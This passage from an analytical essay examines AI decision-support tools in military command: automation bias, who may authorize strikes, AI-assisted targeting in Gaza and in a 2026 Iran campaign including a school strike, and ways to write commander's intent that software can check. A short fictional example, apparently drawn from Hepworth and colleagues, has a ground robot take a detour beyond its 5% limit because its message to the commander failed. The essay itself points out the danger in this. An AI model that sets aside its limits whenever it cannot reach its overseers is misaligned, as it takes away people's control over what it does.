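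Loss of skill could also increase automation bias. In the nine-country study, people with no correct answers in practice switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. In the comparison with cadets, however, practice scores did not significantly predict whether people followed wrong advice. If skill does protect people, a lieutenant who practises less will rely on the software more, and then practise even less. Better software may speed this up. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The remaining errors would then reach the leaders with the least practice at spotting them.

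AI tools could also improve junior leaders' skills. A platoon leader gets few chances to plan an attack in a field exercise, but could plan 20 in an afternoon against a simulation like AGAMOTTO and see how each one fails, if the simulation is realistic enough. Losing some skills may not matter. The skills worth protecting are those a leader needs when the tablet is dead or wrong, such as reading ground and guessing what the enemy will do next.

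One way to protect them is to have leaders choose before the software shows its recommendation, as in the aircraft experiments. This would keep leaders in practice and give them something to compare the advice with. It would take perhaps ten seconds for a simple choice and several minutes for a plan. Units could do it in every exercise and skip it in combat when there is no time for it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also want an "analogue fallback", which units can practise by switching the tools off for part of an exercise.

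Nobody appears to have followed the same junior officers through several years of using AI planning tools, so the speed of any skill loss is unknown. Lieutenants who learned to plan with these tools in the first NGC2 trials will be commanding companies by the early 2030s.

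## Who may order a strike, and who answers for it?

A lieutenant who checks the software's advice well may still not be allowed to act on it. Engagement authority, the power to approve an attack on a particular target, usually belongs to a more senior commander. How senior depends on the target and on how many civilians the attack may kill. Israel in 2023 and the United States in 2025 and 2026 widened that authority while their forces were using AI to find targets. Large numbers of civilians died in both cases, and people have since argued about how much the software was to blame.

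### How commanders share out engagement authority

Rules of engagement are orders that set out when, where and against whom a force may fight. Political leaders and senior commanders approve them and pass them down the chain of command. A subordinate commander can usually tighten them but not loosen them. The rules may be stricter than the law for political or tactical reasons, so loosening them is not in itself unlawful.

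Time pressure changes the procedure. Cox, a former American military lawyer, describes three cases in a reply to Elliott's *Expedient or Reckless?*, an article on Israel's use of AI in Gaza. For a target planned in advance, American staff make a formal estimate of the harm to civilians. For a target that appears suddenly, someone away from the operations centre makes a shortened estimate. When troops are defending themselves, the procedure requires no estimate, though the law still applies. A captain whose company is under fire from a farmhouse can therefore usually call for mortars at once, but would normally have to ask a higher headquarters first if the target were an enemy commander who sleeps there.

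Whether an officer must ask a superior to approve a strike often depends on how many civilians it is expected to harm. The Israeli military sorts strikes into four levels, which allow for no civilian deaths, up to five, up to ten and up to 20, according to *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation. An estimate that is too low makes a strike look more acceptable than it is, and can keep it from reaching the senior officer who might have refused it.

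Commanders make these decisions with advice from lawyers. Cox reviewed thousands of proposed targets and says that on several occasions, raising a concern averted a strike that would have killed civilians. But he considers legal review of every target good practice that is impossible in a large war, and he preferred to train commanders well enough to bring him the doubtful ones. Most companies have no lawyer to ask, so their captains depend on that training.

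### What the law asks of whoever decides

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions places the main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off an attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Israel and the United States have not ratified the treaty, but both accept the core of these duties as binding.

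The duties do not depend on rank. Switzerland was uneasy about this, and when it joined it declared that they bound only officers at battalion level and above. It later withdrew that reservation. A captain who chooses a target on a tablet is deciding upon an attack, regardless of who wrote the software.

Whether that captain is to blame depends largely on which checks were "feasible". Courts judge people on the information reasonably available to them at the time, and AI tools change what is available. If a tablet can show last week's photograph of a building in ten seconds, checking it becomes feasible, and a captain who did not do so has less of an excuse. A casualty limit cannot replace the captain's judgement. Permission to risk up to 20 civilians settles who may approve a strike, but killing 20 civilians to reach one lookout could still be a crime.

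A superior who orders an unlawful attack is liable for the order, and one who did not order it may still be liable under the doctrine of command responsibility. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, this doctrine applies to military commanders who had effective control of the forces that committed the crime, knew or should have known about it, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish it. Courts have not always accepted "should have known" as sufficient. At the 1971 court martial of Captain Ernest Medina, whose company had murdered hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, the judge told the jury that it had to find actual knowledge to convict, and the jury acquitted him.

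Legal command responsibility is much narrower than responsibility in U.S. Army doctrine, where a battalion commander answers for everything the battalion does. It requires a crime by a subordinate, and most war crimes require intent or knowledge. This leaves a gap that software widens. A captain who honestly believed a wrong label has probably committed no crime, in which case the colonel had none to prevent. The colonel could still be liable for their own decisions, such as telling companies to rely on a tool known to mislabel schools. After the 2015 attack on the Kunduz hospital, the U.S. military disciplined 16 people and charged none, on the ground that they had not known they were attacking a hospital.

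Better networks may make it easier to hold commanders accountable. A commander whose screen lists every strike, with its target and expected harm, will struggle to claim ignorance of a pattern.

### The order of 7 October 2023

Hamas-led fighters attacked Israel on the morning of 7 October 2023 and killed about 1,200 people. At 1 p.m. that day, the Israeli military leadership authorized mid-ranking officers to approve strikes that each risked killing up to 20 civilians. The New York Times revealed the order in December 2024, and Reuters' *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* reported the finding.

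In earlier wars in Gaza, Kingsley reports, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. They could sometimes risk hurting five, and rarely ten or more. The new order also added the lowest-ranking fighters to the targets, let the military bomb them at home among their families, and made warning shots optional. The next day, a second order capped the number of civilians endangered by all strikes combined at 500 a day. Michael Schmitt, a law scholar at West Point, thought officers might read the cap as a quota, much as Ukrainian crews might read a monthly target for kills. The military removed the cap two days after setting it.

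*Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* reports that Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, recorded 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. That was almost five times as many as the group had recorded in any comparable period anywhere since its founding a decade earlier.

### Two accounts of the software

The two tools that attracted most of the attention were Lavender, which lists people whom Israeli intelligence suspects of being militants, and Gospel, which connects intelligence reports to places, such as a militant's family home. +972 Magazine and The Guardian, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked 37,000 men as potential targets and that an analyst typically spent about 20 seconds on each before approving the recommendation.

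The Israeli military replied that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It said that officers always verified the automated tools' output and that superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone. It acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed but said its forces had always followed the law, citing the scale of the Hamas attack, the tunnels and the militants' practice of hiding among civilians. The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan add that the tools were used only at a preliminary stage, and that lawyers and more senior intelligence officers then reviewed the recommendations and sometimes sent them back.

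Elliott, a war-crimes researcher, thinks the two accounts are largely compatible, because the Israeli side describes how the tools and procedure are supposed to work, while the newspapers' sources describe what people did with them in the first weeks. Kingsley's later interviews support this. Some officers confirmed a man as a militant only after hearing him talk about his own role in Hamas's military wing. In other units, three officers said, it was enough for his name to appear in Lavender. At least eight officers said the amount of checking varied by unit, as one would expect when a force delegates a decision quickly without settling how to make it.

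Elliott also estimates how much review was possible. The air force announced that it struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He guesses that about ten lawyers were on duty for targeting at any time, which would give each about 17 minutes per target. Cox objects that not every target needs a lawyer, that the media's anonymous sources may be biased, and that Elliott wrongly wants to keep intelligence and operations staff apart. The first objection is fair, and the number of lawyers is only a guess. But the duty to verify applies even when no lawyer is involved. Kingsley's report also draws on more than 100 soldiers and officials, which makes it hard to dismiss the accounts of hasty reviews as coming from a few disgruntled sources.

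The haste was also partly a choice. Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At an hour each, 100 analysts working ten-hour days would need 37 days. Israel had hundreds of intelligence officers on the task, so it could have checked every name properly within weeks, though not days. Each strike would still have needed a fresh check, because confirming who a man is does not show where he will be that night or who will be with him.

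### Was it the order or the software?

The wider authority and the AI tools multiplied each other's effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officers find 20 possible targets a day by hand and 100 with software, and that strict rules let them strike 10% of these and wide rules 50%:

| | Strict rules | Wide rules |
|---|---|---|
| Targets found by hand | 2 strikes a day | 10 |
| Targets found with software | 10 | 50 |

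Each change alone adds eight strikes a day, but together they add 48. Most of the increase occurs only when both changes are made, so there is no correct way to divide it between them. Wide rules also allow more deaths per strike, which the table does not show.

The timing of the strikes in Gaza helps separate the effect of the order from that of new tools. Eleven officers and officials told Kingsley that the air force ran through much of its pre-war list of vetted targets within days. The first and most intense strikes therefore hit many places that officers had already researched, and the order explains those strikes better than any new tool does. One target was Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Israel had known who he was since at least 2014, when the military warned his neighbours and fired a small projectile at his house before destroying it. Nobody died. On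 10 October 2023 the military bombed, without warning, a house he was visiting and killed him and 20 relatives, according to his brother.

Once the old list ran out, the software mattered more, because officers could not otherwise have found new low-ranking targets nearly as fast. Later events show that the software did not determine the level of bombing. On 5 November the military began to require special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no immediate threat, and it tightened the rules again in January. Munitions use fell from nearly 15,000 a month in October and November to under 2,500 a month between February and May. The military kept its software throughout, but it was also saving ammunition, so the tighter rules do not account for the whole drop.

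Some of the worst errors came from a much cruder method of estimating how many people were in a building. Officers usually assumed that its residents had fled at the same rate as the neighbourhood, which they judged from mobile phone use. On 16 November the military, aiming at what it said was a tunnel, hit a house in a mostly empty part of Gaza City. This method would have given an estimate of only a handful of people inside. Two surviving brothers counted 52, of whom at least 42 died. A correct estimate would have put the strike far above the limit for mid-ranking officers, so the error may have determined who made the decision as well as what they decided.

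By December 2024, Israel was known to have dismissed two officers over the air campaign, both for a drone strike on foreign aid workers, and had charged nobody. A military panel was looking into hundreds of other strikes. In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister, and Yoav Gallant, his former defence minister, partly on the ground that they were responsible as civilian superiors for attacks directed at civilians. Israel rejects the accusations and the court's jurisdiction.

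### Iran, 2026

The American campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026 "at the direction of the President", according to *U.S. Forces Launch Operation Epic Fury* (2026) by US Central Command (CENTCOM). Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said he had given Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads CENTCOM, "maxed out" authority in place of restrictive rules of engagement, according to Tampa Free Press' *War Leaders At CENTCOM Report Over 200 Targets Hit Inside Iran*. How Cooper divided that authority among his subordinates is not public.

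The AI tools were also used at a high level of command. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that officials relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

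One of the first day's targets was an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and Iranian state media gave 168. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, but reporters have pieced together much of what went wrong:

- The building had once been part of the naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard next door. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes at the site and recorded them in a tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an investigation by the Los Angeles Times.
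- Central Command officers made the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026) gives this as a preliminary finding). When such data is old, officers are supposed to check it against recent imagery, The New York Times (2026) reported.
- Maven, working from records that still listed a military site, included the school among its recommended targets. Some staff trusted its recommendations too much, and specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site. Both claims come from Bloomberg's sources in the internal review, as summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).
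- Senior officers had received warnings that the target data was badly out of date and went ahead for the sake of "expediency", CNN's sources said, according to Common Dreams.

No public account names the officer who approved the target. American doctrine leaves the decision to a commander, and target vetting, a separate check of the intelligence, is optional. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone began vetting for this strike. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. This was his own assessment, though nothing published contradicts it.

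Official investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, according to KEYT, and an official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and through several layers. O'Connor reported on 26 November that the findings were still unreleased. In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, and concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report, which is not legally binding.

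People close to the campaign disagree about the software's role. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former officers and others who blame human error. An article in Lawfare similarly blames a deeply flawed targeting process, whether or not it used AI. Bloomberg's account, seven months later, says Maven passed on the error and staff failed to question it. These explanations are compatible. People left the record uncorrected, and the software copied it onto a list that looked newly made. Compiling such lists had taken hours in earlier conflicts and now took minutes, leaving less time in which somebody might have looked at the building. The same record could also have misled a slower staff, as a wrong address did in Belgrade in 1999.

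As in Gaza, the authority to use force had widened. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that before the war the administration lowered the level of approval required for lethal force and ended a programme for reducing civilian harm. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the department cut the staff who did this work and developed an AI assistant to speed it up. In June Cooper sent his commanders a memo reminding them of their duty to protect civilians. His spokesman called it a general reminder, according to *In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (Breaking Defense, 2026).

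Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had spared civilians by making strikes more accurate, a benefit that supporters of AI targeting often predict. That finding alone does not show that Maven made things worse, because the rules and the scale of the fighting changed too. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that a force that does not assess the effects of its strikes can't tell whether its tools are helping. The Israeli military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, so it could not test its phone-based estimates either.

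In Gaza, many officers received the authority to order strikes, and they checked targets in different ways. In Iran, the tools and the authority were concentrated in a senior headquarters with far more staff and satellite imagery than any battalion, yet it struck a school in Minab because of an old record. Keeping the decision at a senior level gives little protection if nobody there looks at the target. Giving it to a captain would not have helped at Minab, because no American soldier could see the school. But if a platoon had been watching a building like that one, its report of children in the yard would have been better evidence than anything in the database.

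### What current policy covers

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last rewrote in 2023, sets its policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review most weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves before the department develops or fields them. The directive covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected, but exempts them from that review. Under its definitions, headquarters software that recommends targets for a person to approve isn't a weapon system, so Maven could put a school on a target list without being subject to the review, which is the directive's main safeguard.

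In a January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth set out to make the military an "AI-first" force and told officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its users want. He also called for contracts that let the military use AI models for any lawful purpose. The department then fell out publicly with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude model inside Maven, which wanted to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Neither side's terms would have stopped the Minab strike, because software that recommends a target to an officer is not a fully autonomous weapon.

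The UN talks have a similar limit. Since 2017 a group of government experts has met in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons. It works by consensus, so one country can block a text. Hepworth and colleagues note that the group has moved from the phrase "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is easier to agree on but also harder to violate. Both phrases are about weapons that act without further human input, and neither deals directly with an analyst who approves a recommendation every 20 seconds.

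Some existing rules apply to decision support. A declaration on responsible military AI, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of countries endorsed, covers it but is not binding. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. Additional Protocol I requires its parties to review the legality of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", and some lawyers think targeting software counts as a "method". The firmest rule is still the old duty to verify a target, which binds the person who decides, whatever the software recommended. That duty does not specify how long a check should take or what a display must show.

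### Control or command?

Campaigners introduced "meaningful human control" to the debate on autonomous weapons in about 2013. The term has no agreed definition, but most versions require that a person knows enough about the target and its surroundings to judge an attack, has time to do so, and can stop it. Hepworth and colleagues want to replace it with "meaningful human command". They argue that control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who direct them in detail, and that this becomes a hindrance as machines grow more capable. In their view, a commander should set the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, as in mission command, and remain responsible for what follows.

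One objection to the meaningful command standard is that it makes responsibility too remote. An admiral who tells a headquarters to destroy Iran's navy and avoid civilian sites has given a sound intent with a clear limit. If that is enough for meaningful command, the Minab strike may well have met the standard, even though nobody who approved it seems to have known what the building was. Meaningful control would have required somebody to know, so the strike appears to have failed that standard.

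Hepworth and colleagues reasonably reply that commanders have always been responsible for things they did not see. A colonel is responsible for a captain's attack at the other end of the valley. But the captain can refuse an unlawful order, notice children in the yard and stand trial. If a machine replaces the captain, the colonel remains responsible, but the only other person who might have refused is gone. With decision support the captain is still there, so this objection applies less, provided that the captain has the time and information to say no. Automation bias and a queue of recommendations can undermine the captain's ability to refuse without changing anyone's formal authority.

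Gaza gives the proposal better support. A person approved each strike there, so the early campaign could have passed a test that required only human approval. But the orders of the first days did most to shape the campaign, because they set who could be a target and how many bystanders an officer could put at risk. A standard that covers only the analyst's 20-second review misses the generals who made so short a review seem acceptable, and meaningful command would start with those generals.

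Command is also the more realistic standard where nobody can judge each shot. The captain of an Aegis ship exercises judgement by setting the conditions for automatic fire, since no crew could approve every interception in time. That works tolerably well over open sea, where few things can be mistaken for a missile, although even there the Vincennes shot down an airliner, killing 290 people. It is much harder to write conditions that distinguish a school from a barracks in a town.

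Hepworth and colleagues are therefore right that command deserves more attention, but have not shown that it can replace control. The law already requires both. The people who set the limits answer for them, and whoever decides on an attack must still do everything feasible to identify the target.

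## How should intent be written when units decide faster?

Generals may go hours or days without revising the limits they set for a campaign, and captains with AI tools make many decisions in that time. Suppose a headquarters updates its intent every six hours. A unit that makes a decision every ten minutes makes 36 between updates, and a unit that makes one every two minutes makes 180. If each decision independently has a 1% chance of departing from the intent, the chance of at least one departure is 30% (1 − 0.99³⁶) for the slower unit and 84% (1 − 0.99¹⁸⁰) for the faster one.

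The 1% rate is only illustrative, and real departures would cluster, because a captain who has misread the intent will depart from it repeatedly. Still, the faster unit clearly has to be much more careful. To keep its risk at 30%, it can depart from the intent only once in about 500 decisions. Otherwise, headquarters must update the intent every 72 minutes.

### When speed helps

Most of the 180 decisions may be unnecessary. If the situation changes in an important way every half hour, it does so 12 times between updates. A unit that decides every ten minutes would respond five minutes late on average, and one that decides every two minutes would respond one minute late. Responding four minutes sooner can save a platoon from artillery fire, but it hardly matters when choosing a supply route. The 168 decisions that don't follow an important change at best confirm the plan and at worst disturb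 it, for instance by moving a platoon that a neighbour was relying on. If the unit watched constantly but reconsidered its plan only after an important change, it would make 12 decisions, and its risk of a departure would fall to 11%.

Lacey makes the most extreme case for speed in *Humanity's Last Order* (2026), arguing that once AI can match people at every mental task, any military that has people approve or even supervise its actions will lose. He reports that Maven made targeting five times faster and that adding Claude made it ten times faster again. But hitting more targets does not necessarily bring a force closer to its purpose. Lacey expects commander's intent to become decisive, since people would have little other influence once fighting started.

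Headquarters could also update its intent more often. In the U.S. Army research paper *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) expect AI to compress the "battle rhythm", a headquarters' daily cycle of meetings and briefings. But every update has to reach each company, and somebody there has to read it. It is usually better to write an intent that will still be true in six hours, which means relying on the purpose more than the method.

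### Reference cases and distilled guidance

Several proposals aim to express intent in a form that both people and software can use. Jensen and Kwon would start with a shared stock of cases. Soldiers would work through past or invented battles in decision games and map exercises, and the Army would record their decisions as data. The software would later use these records to interpret a soldier's orders, then estimate how well the means fit the ends and how likely the mission is to succeed given the unit's readiness.

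That estimate might help a commander see that an order is too much for a company, but nobody appears to have tested the idea. One difficulty is that the record of a captain holding a bridge may not include the reason. The software might match the case to a new situation because the rivers look alike, when the captain was concerned about the time of the next convoy. The records would therefore need to include reasons as well as decisions.

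Matei and Reed focus on how information passes between levels of command. In condensation, software turns video, images and written reports into structured records as they go up the chain. One type of database stores links, such as which units depend on which bridge. Another groups items by meaning, so a search for "crossing" also finds a report about a ford. In distillation, software searches these records for information relevant to a commander's most important questions and sends down an answer, a ranked set of options or a short account. The approach draws on research showing that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse.

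Using software to summarise information at each echelon is sensible for facts but riskier for intent. If the software shortens the commander's purpose at each echelon, a platoon leader receives a paraphrase of a paraphrase. It would be safer to summarise the facts and send the purpose down in the commander's own words.

Matei and Reed propose four measures of success: how much data arrives, how quickly software makes it usable, how long the whole decision cycle takes, and how far users trust the results. All four could improve while companies drifted from their commander's intent. Because trust is measured partly by how often people adopt recommendations, a captain who accepted every recommendation would score best on it. The one trial they cite, the West Point simulation, measured only speed. A test like Shattuck's, which checks whether subordinates' responses match their commander's intent,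 would be more useful.

### Formal command languages

Armed forces have worked for years on languages for writing orders that computers can read. *Approaches to Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2018), a NATO workshop report, describes one of these, Coalition Battle Management Language, as a standard for conveying a commander's intent to command systems, simulations and automated forces. Its basic form covers who does what, where, when and why.

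Even this is ambiguous for a machine. Tolk, Blais and colleagues (2009) point out in *Conceptual Requirements for Command and Control Languages* that "where" might mean the unit's location or the location of the action. A machine also needs prohibitions, such as not crossing a certain line, as explicit tasks. It must distinguish an aim to achieve something from an aim to prevent something, a distinction that seems trivial to most people.

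Time is easier to formalise. Allen's interval algebra describes how two periods can relate, for example when one comes before, overlaps or falls within the other. Software can use it to find that "withdraw only after the brigade has crossed" conflicts with "withdraw by midnight" if the crossing will last until one o'clock. Tolk and colleagues say conditions like "supplies are sufficient for the attack" are the hardest to formalise. The fuel required depends on the ground, the weather and the type of operation, and the ammunition required depends on the enemy and on how well trained the soldiers are.

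Hieb and Schade (2007) describe a tension between making an order unambiguous enough for a computer to process and making it expressive enough to convey what the commander wants. George Mason University's *Intent-based Networking for Distributed Command and Control (IBODC2)* is a current attempt to do both. It is developing an ontology of commander's intent, a formal vocabulary that defines things and the relations between them, so that software can use logic to reason about an intent.

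These languages have been tested more than the other proposals, but the tests have been narrower. OpenC2SIM's *Welcome to the C2SIM Project Home* provides software for a 2024 version of the language and orders from 2019 tests at CWIX, a NATO exercise for checking whether members' systems work together. Such tests can show that one system reads another's orders, but not that the receiving system would do what the commander meant.

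Officers are also unlikely to write in a formal language under fire, so language models may have to translate for them. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) had six models translate goals written by video game testers into a formal planning language. Every model was right more than 92% of the time, and the best reached 96%. If each clause in a ten-clause order has a 96% chance of correct translation, the whole order comes through correctly only 66% of the time. Newer models probably do better, but some of the failures came from ambiguous wording, which even a better model can't resolve reliably without asking what the writer meant.

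### Advance control directives

In a chapter also titled *Meaningful human command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Devitt (2023) proposes an advance control directive for autonomous systems that will act when nobody can intervene. Devitt models it on the advance care directives that patients have written since the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding in case they later can't speak for themselves.

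A commander would work through scenarios in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They would slow the simulation down for a system that normally acts too fast for people to follow, and speed it up for one that does almost nothing for days. They would then write a directive setting out which missions the system may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, the legal duties, and who is responsible for what, and the commander would sign it. In the field, the system would compare what it senses with the scenarios, act within the directive, and hand over a record once the communications link returned.

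Devitt's reasoning answers part of Lacey's argument. Training can speed up habits and rules of thumb, but not careful deliberation, so people should deliberate before the fighting starts. Devitt acknowledges, however, that the medical precedent is not very encouraging. Much evidence suggests that care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes in ways that earlier conversations did not cover. In combat, an enemy will deliberately create changes that earlier deliberation did not cover.

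Devitt replies that a machine can be restricted to functions that people are able to plan for, and that it will not depart from what was agreed. Devitt reports no test of this proposal. Such consistency also has a drawback, since a captain who sees children in a yard ought to change the plan. Decision support leaves the captain in command, so a directive for it could be much shorter and cover only what the software may do without approval.

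Commanders have to specify in any such directive which limits still apply when the link is down. In a fictional story by Hepworth and colleagues, a ground robot is carrying a wounded soldier to surgery, under orders to notify the commander before any change of route that adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The robot's message fails to get through, so it takes the detour, and the commander approves it afterwards. The decision was sensible, but if a machine may set aside a limit whenever it can't reach anyone, the limit no longer constrains it when it is unsupervised.

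### A river crossing, rewritten

Suppose a battalion commander orders B Company to hold a bridge overnight and first writes this intent: "Defend the crossing aggressively from the east bank, with mortars covering the far approaches, so that the brigade can cross. At the end, we control the crossing and are ready for further tasks."

This is a fairly ordinary statement. Wavell Room (2021), a British military website, offers a similar model for a brigade that has to seize three crossings in York. It stresses speed and darkness and tells the teams to "pursue until apprehended". A soldier grasps the spirit at once, but software could check little except whether the brigade held the three sites. The battalion commander might rewrite B Company's intent like this at 22:00:

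> **Purpose:** Get the brigade across the river tonight so that it can relieve the garrison at the rail junction.
> **End state:** The brigade is across, and B Company can still fight.
> **Priorities, in order:** (1) Keep the bridge fit for tanks. (2) Keep the company able to fight. (3) Destroy the enemy where that protects the bridge.
> **Prohibited effects:** Our shells landing within 200 metres of the bridge or the clinic. Our troops entering C Company's area before it acknowledges. These prohibitions stay in force even if the link fails or the order expires.
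> **Acceptable risk:** Up to one platoon out of action to save the bridge.
> **Cancelled if:** The brigade crosses elsewhere, or the bridge can no longer carry tanks. In that case, look for another way to serve the purpose, and report.
> **Expires:** 04:00. Without new orders, stay in place and start no attacks.

The east bank and the mortar plan have gone, because the captain can choose those. The purpose now covers what the brigade will do after crossing. An article in Small Wars Journal describes this "expanded purpose" as part of American doctrine, separate from the immediate reason in the mission statement. Software can help with every part of the new version, but to very different degrees:

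| Part | What software can check | What a person must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether the order includes one | Whether a plan serves it |
| End state | Which units have reported crossing | Whether the company can still fight |
| Priorities | Which plan ranks higher, given estimates of its effects | Whether to believe the estimates |
| Prohibited effects | Planned shots and routes against distances and boundaries | Whether the map is right about the clinic |
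| Acceptable risk | Predicted losses against the limit | Whether the bridge is still worth them |
| Cancelling assumptions | Reports that match the wording | Events that amount to the same thing |
| Expiry | The time | What to do if nobody renews the order |

At 01:10 the link to battalion fails. Twenty minutes later an enemy shell cracks one of the bridge's piers. The company's drone still shows a bridge across the river, so the software keeps listing it as open. An engineer sergeant inspects the pier, decides that the bridge will carry trucks but not tanks, and enters this on a tablet. The software matches the entry to the second cancelling assumption and alerts the captain.

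Under the first version of the intent, the captain would probably have kept defending a bridge that the brigade's tanks could no longer use. Under the second, the captain knows that the original task has lapsed but the brigade still has to cross. There is a gravel ford two kilometres south, in C Company's area. The captain reaches C Company by short-range radio, waits for the acknowledgement, and sends one platoon with the engineer to test the ford. The other two platoons keep the bridge open for trucks, and a motorcyclist takes the news to battalion.

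The software checks the platoon's route and rejects a mortar target 150 metres from the clinic. It can't determine whether the riverbed will support a column of tanks or whether the enemy has left the ford open as a trap. No sensor had detected that the bridge was too weak, so the software depended entirely on the sergeant for that information.

An enemy who guessed the cancelling assumptions could fake a report of damage and lure the company away from a sound bridge. A matching report should therefore prompt the captain to check, and should not cancel the task automatically. If the order expired at 04:00 while the link was still down, nobody would have a duty to guard the trucks, so the last line includes an instruction for that case.

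No trial of orders in this form appears to have been published, but one would cost little to run. Officers already practise on similar problems. *The Commander's Intent* (Graves, 2001), for example, includes a decision game in which a U.S. Marine company has to secure a bridge with its reserve some 15 km away. Researchers could give half of a group of captains the old style of intent and half the new one, then present both halves with the same unexpected problem, a cracked bridge pier.

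### Does more detail destroy initiative?

The rewritten intent is about 140 words, roughly four times as long as the first, and many officers would object to the length. In *Commander's Intent: Less is Better*, Dotterer, a U.S. Army captain, reports that observers at an Army training centre often saw company commanders give such lengthy guidance under the heading of intent that it was hard to tell the intent from the plan. Dotterer blames this for missions that fell short. A subordinate who has to search seven headings for permission may also stop looking for opportunities.

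Telling a unit what it must not do usually leaves it more options than telling it how to do the job. Suppose the captain has 20 workable plans. An order to defend from the east bank with mortars on the far approaches may leave only one of them, while a ban on shelling near the clinic might rule out only three. Such limits are also not new. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025) counts defined objectives, targets and restrictions among the ordinary practices that already give commanders acceptable, though not absolute, control over soldiers working with machines.

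This reply is correct but incomplete, because each limit reduces the number of plans the captain can choose from. If each of ten limits rules out 15% of the plans that remain, the captain is left with about four of the original 20. Even one limit, such as the ban on shells within 200 metres, may prevent the captain from saving the bridge if enemy infantry reach it.

A useful rule is to include a limit only if it protects something the subordinate can't see or weigh. The order should include the boundary because the captain may not know where C Company's soldiers are. It should leave the choice of bank to the captain, who can see whether the east bank is a good position. The commander should also check whether each line would still make sense if the enemy came from the other direction.

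People and software need different amounts of detail. Tolk and colleagues note that a recipient who can plan may need only the name of a task, while a machine that can't plan may need every step. The soldiers could memorise the purpose, the end state and the prohibited effects, and the tablet could hold the rest. The two versions may come to differ, so the order should say that the short one prevails.

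A text on intent from Colorado Firecamp, which trains wildland firefighters, argues that the U.S. Army diluted the German approach when it adopted it. German senior commanders relied on knowing each subordinate personally, but the 1993 American manual covered the structure and content of intent statements and left out trust. A format with seven headings could easily repeat that mistake, because a form can't adjust for a battalion commander's knowledge that one captain is cautious and another reckless. The commander will need to stress different lines to each of them.

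### Brief-backs

In a brief-back, a subordinate explains the order to the commander in their own words before acting on it. Armies use brief-backs routinely, but one that covers only the plan can miss a misunderstanding of the purpose. The company commanders in Shattuck's study had briefed back their orders, and most still failed to match their commander's intent once the plan no longer fitted the situation. The commander should therefore also ask a question or two about what the subordinate would do if the plan failed.

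Software can give a brief-back too. *How a machine can understand the command intent* (Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that reads an intent written in ordinary language, shows the commander a visual version of what it has extracted, and turns the intent into a measure for comparing plans. Platoon commanders of the 11th Airmobile Brigade who tried it appreciated the feedback and were positively surprised by how much the tool understood. Their reactions are encouraging, but they are opinions, and users who expected little are easy to surprise. A more demanding trial would plant mistakes in the tool's version of the intent and count how many the commanders noticed.

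A brief-back from software is most useful when it shows what the order leaves out. *OrbitTAMP* (2026), a system for planning spacecraft manoeuvres, instructs its language model to extract only what the operator has stated and to leave the rest unspecified. The same rule would suit an army because, if the tool fills a blank with a plausible guess, the order looks complete and the commander has no reason to look for the gap.

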